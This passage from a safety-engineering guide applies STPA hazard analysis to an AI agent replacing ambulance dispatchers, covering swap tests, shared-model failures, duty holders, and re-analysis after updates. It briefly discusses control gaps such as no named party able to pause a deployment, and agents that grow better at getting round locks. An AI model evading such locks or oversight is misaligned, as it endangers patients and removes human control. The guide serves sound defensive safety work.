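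One of the listed characteristics is that an AI can process information faster than its controller. If a fault appeared at all 100 desks, the agent would handle about 333 more calls in the 20 minutes the manager took to understand it. Another is that an organisation comes to depend on a valuable AI. The manager may understand the fault at once and still hesitate to act, because there is nobody else to answer the phones.

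### Step 4: the swap test

For each safety constraint, the analysts list everything that helps ensure it is met while the present occupant fills the role. Then they imagine a different occupant in the role and cross out whatever would no longer work.

| Constraint on the dispatcher | Support when a person has the job | After the swap to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do not recall an ambulance from a dying patient unless another can arrive in time | Professional discipline, and the prospect of an inquiry | Do not count on either. Add the lock. |
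| Send an ambulance within T minutes | Limits on working hours keep dispatchers alert | The agent does not tire, but it needs the vendor's servers. Keep staff ready to take over. |
| End an assignment when the call no longer needs the ambulance | At every change of shift, the new dispatcher goes through the open assignments | There is no change of shift. Schedule a review. |
| Send an ambulance when one is free and a patient is in danger | An overwhelmed dispatcher shouts for help | The agent may not. Add an alarm for waiting calls. |

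The test is meant to find entries like the third row. The service limits shifts because people get tired, and a manager could sensibly drop the limit for an agent that doesn't. But the limit also meant that someone new looked at the desk's work twice a day. Nobody had recorded this as a safety measure, and dropping the limit would remove it without anyone deciding to.

The analysts should also run the test with a person replacing the agent, because people have to take over when the service stops the agent. If the service has raised the load from ten calls an hour to thirty since the agent arrived, one person can't meet the time limit at that desk. Withdrawing the agent's permissions then replaces one hazard with another unless the service can quickly staff more desks.

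Rismani and colleagues made a related comparison by drawing the sepsis warning system twice. The diagram had two main control actions when doctors could ignore the warning and three when they had to use it. The swap test also compares the supports behind the arrows, which may change even when every arrow stays in place.

This method is weak because it reveals only supports that somebody can name. Managers may not know that crews mention closed bridges in passing, so the analysts need to ask the crews and the dispatchers, preferably while humans still do the dispatching.

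### Step 5: one model in several roles

Suppose the ambulance service uses one language model to summarise calls, send ambulances and check decisions to recall them. The control diagram shows these roles as three boxes, but one error in the model can affect all of them. If the model treats "barely breathing" as a reassuring sign, it may write "breathing" in the summary, propose recalling the ambulance and then approve the recall. The analysts should write this as one loss scenario that covers all three boxes, rather than as three separate mistakes.

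Analysts can use the occupant records to group roles that share a model, a set of instructions or a data feed. People belong in these groups too, such as a supervisor who reads only the agent's summary, or two dispatchers who took the same course.

Agents that share a model may fail together, and the service can plant errors to estimate how often this happens. A model from another company may make the same mistakes, so the service might do better to add software that detects gasping, or a person who listens to the recording.

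Hazard analysis is also a role that an AI may partly fill, if the analysts use a language model to suggest scenarios. A model that fails to link gasping with possible cardiac arrest may misjudge an emergency call and also leave that scenario out of the hazard analysis.

### Step 6: duties for people who can act

Rismani and colleagues use the control diagram to trace a harm to its source. If the sepsis warning contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the cause might be a gap in the data, a badly trained model or a doctor who misunderstands the alarm. A different group can correct each cause, and the causes may combine. For A-1, the trace leads to the company that supplies the transcripts and to whoever at the service decided that the agent would work from text alone.

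The analyst then assigns each duty to a holder with the means to carry it out. The holder is always a person or an organisation, as in Singh and Chopra.

| Duty | Holder | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lock on recalls working | Head of dispatch software | Change the software or restore an earlier version |
| Correct a fault in the model | Vendor | Retrain the model, by a deadline in the contract |
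| Put the agent on more desks | Director of operations | Approve the change after tests |
| Take the agent off the desks | Duty manager | Withdraw its permissions and call in staff |

A simple way to check whether the holder of a role can carry out a duty is to ask what they would do at three in the morning. If a duty manager would have to ring the person who has the password, either that person should hold the duty or the duty manager should have the password. Similarly, a supervisor who has one minute to review each proposal cannot be responsible for catching errors that take five minutes to find.

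The last two rows belong together because an organisation may provide for only one of them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examines AI developers' published safety frameworks together with the law. It finds four control actions with no named executor, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a deployment. It also finds a named controller who could expand a deployment but none who could contract it. Companies may have assigned these powers internally without publishing this. An ambulance service knows its own arrangements, so it has less excuse for a gap.

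### Step 7: repeat after a change

Hong and colleagues treat changing a model or prompt as a control action like any other. In their example of an app that recommends walking trails, one unsafe control action is upgrading the language model without enough analysis. In the corresponding loss scenario, data scientists trust the new version's improvements and do not check how it works with the rest of the system.

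The managers of the dispatch centre therefore need rows of their own:

UCA-6: Manager installs a new model version when that version mistakes gasping for breathing [H-1]

UCA-7: Manager keeps the old model version when it causes bad recalls and a repaired version is available [H-1]

A missing test belongs in a loss scenario for UCA-6. UCA-7 is included because a service that worries about updates may decide never to install one.

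The guideline by Rismani and colleagues advises updating the analysis, especially when the control diagram changes. A new model version leaves the diagram exactly as it was, so the service needs additional triggers. How much it repeats can depend on the change:

- After a change to the instructions, the analysts review the scenarios about responsibilities and decisions, and replay recorded calls.
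- After a change of model version, they also update the occupant record and the list of roles that share a model.
- After a change of permissions, they go back to the unsafe control actions, because the agent may now be able to give a command that nobody has analysed.

The Kiro outage is a reason to take the last of these seriously. Safeguards can also become inadequate even if the agent is given no new permissions. If an update makes the agent better at getting round obstacles, a lock that used to be adequate may need retesting.

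### The extra work

The most practical objection is that hazard analysis already takes too long, and writing scenarios for a second occupant adds more work. Hong and colleagues note that STPA needs experts and a lot of labour, which is why few developers outside the traditional safety-critical industries use it.

Rismani and colleagues say in their guideline that two to five loss scenarios per unsafe control action are usually easy to find. A dispatch centre with 70 unsafe control actions would then have 140 to 350 scenarios. Considering a second occupant doesn't double this number, because many scenarios about radios, vehicles and crews stay the same. Thomas reports that experts on a real project needed less than 15 minutes to suggest why a controller might make a certain unsafe decision. At that rate, asking about a second occupant for all 70 actions would take at most 17.5 hours, plus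 the time to write up the answers and act on them. A service that doesn't have that much time could start with recalls and other commands that can quickly kill somebody.

Language models can make the lists cheaper to produce. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help analyse the trail app. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, and the model got through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. With human supervision, it then merged the hazards into 50. The work had shifted from writing the list to reading it and deciding what mattered, and the researchers went on to explore controllers for only three of the 50 hazards.

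*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for safety analysis. The hazards it finds include a call to the model that nobody logs, two documents that come from different model versions without anyone being told, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A vendor that supplied the description of its own agent would have an interest in how that description read.

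### Records that go out of date

An occupant record may be wrong within a week, and a wrong record can be worse than none if managers rely on it. To reduce this risk, the service can include the model version, the date and a copy of the instructions in the record. The dispatch software can then compare the record with what is running and alert the duty manager if they differ.

This misses changes that the vendor doesn't announce. Replaying recorded calls every night would reveal some of them, but a small shift on a rare kind of call could still get through. The lock should therefore not depend on the record being right.

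Records about people also go out of date, for instance when the service changes its shifts or training course, but usually this happens more slowly and someone is there to complain about it.

### People who already use AI

Treating the controller as either a person or an AI agent may be too simple for many dispatch centres. A dispatcher might read an AI summary of each call and accept most of the software's suggestions. If managers discourage dispatchers from departing from those suggestions, the software may in effect be the controller, as with the sepsis warning.

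The analysts should treat "a person with this AI tool" as a third occupant with its own column in the record. The person is still accountable for the decision but shares a source of error with every desk that uses the tool, and anyone who can influence the summary can influence the recall. The analysts should also add a loss scenario in which the dispatcher stops listening after reading "breathing" in the summary. The swap test from "person" to "person with AI" may then show that some of the old supports are already gone. Staff may also use tools that the service never approved, and the analysts are more likely to hear about these if staff won't be punished for answering honestly.

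A person and an AI agent may both make decisions in the same role, as when an ambulance dispatcher handles the hard calls and leaves the easy ones to an agent. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* starts from similar arrangements in human teams, which set up roles, change who has authority, coordinate and help one another. When a role is shared like this, the record must state who has authority over which calls, and the analysts should look for commands that are safe alone but unsafe together. For example, if the dispatcher and the agent assign the last free ambulance to different patients at the same moment, each decision is reasonable, but one patient gets no ambulance.

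### Is it better than a uniform analysis?

None of the work discussed so far reports a trial that compares a separate analysis for each kind of occupant with a uniform one. The case for the procedure rests on the differences between people and AI agents, and on examples such as A-1.

Some evidence supports the published methods. Thomas lists 14 applications of the formal scenario method, in fields from nuclear power to online software, and reports that in every one it found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. Some were flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. But each system had been analysed before with older methods, and a second analysis with any method might have found something new. Rismani and colleagues piloted their guideline with graduate students and in workshops, which helped make it clearer but did not measure how many hazards it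 finds.

A fair trial would give several teams the same dispatch centre and the same number of hours. Half the teams would write scenarios for "the dispatcher", and half would write separate scenarios for a human dispatcher and an AI agent. Each method needs several teams because, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges, different analysts would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards from the same material. Judges who did not know which method each team had used could check the scenarios for people against past incidents and those for the AI agent by replaying calls.

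The number of scenarios would matter less than whether they led to different remedies. In the dispatcher example, the main result of the trial would be how many of the uniform teams noticed that the lock fails for a gasping patient, and that the person and the agent need different remedies. Some teams probably would, especially those with a member who had worked at a dispatch desk.
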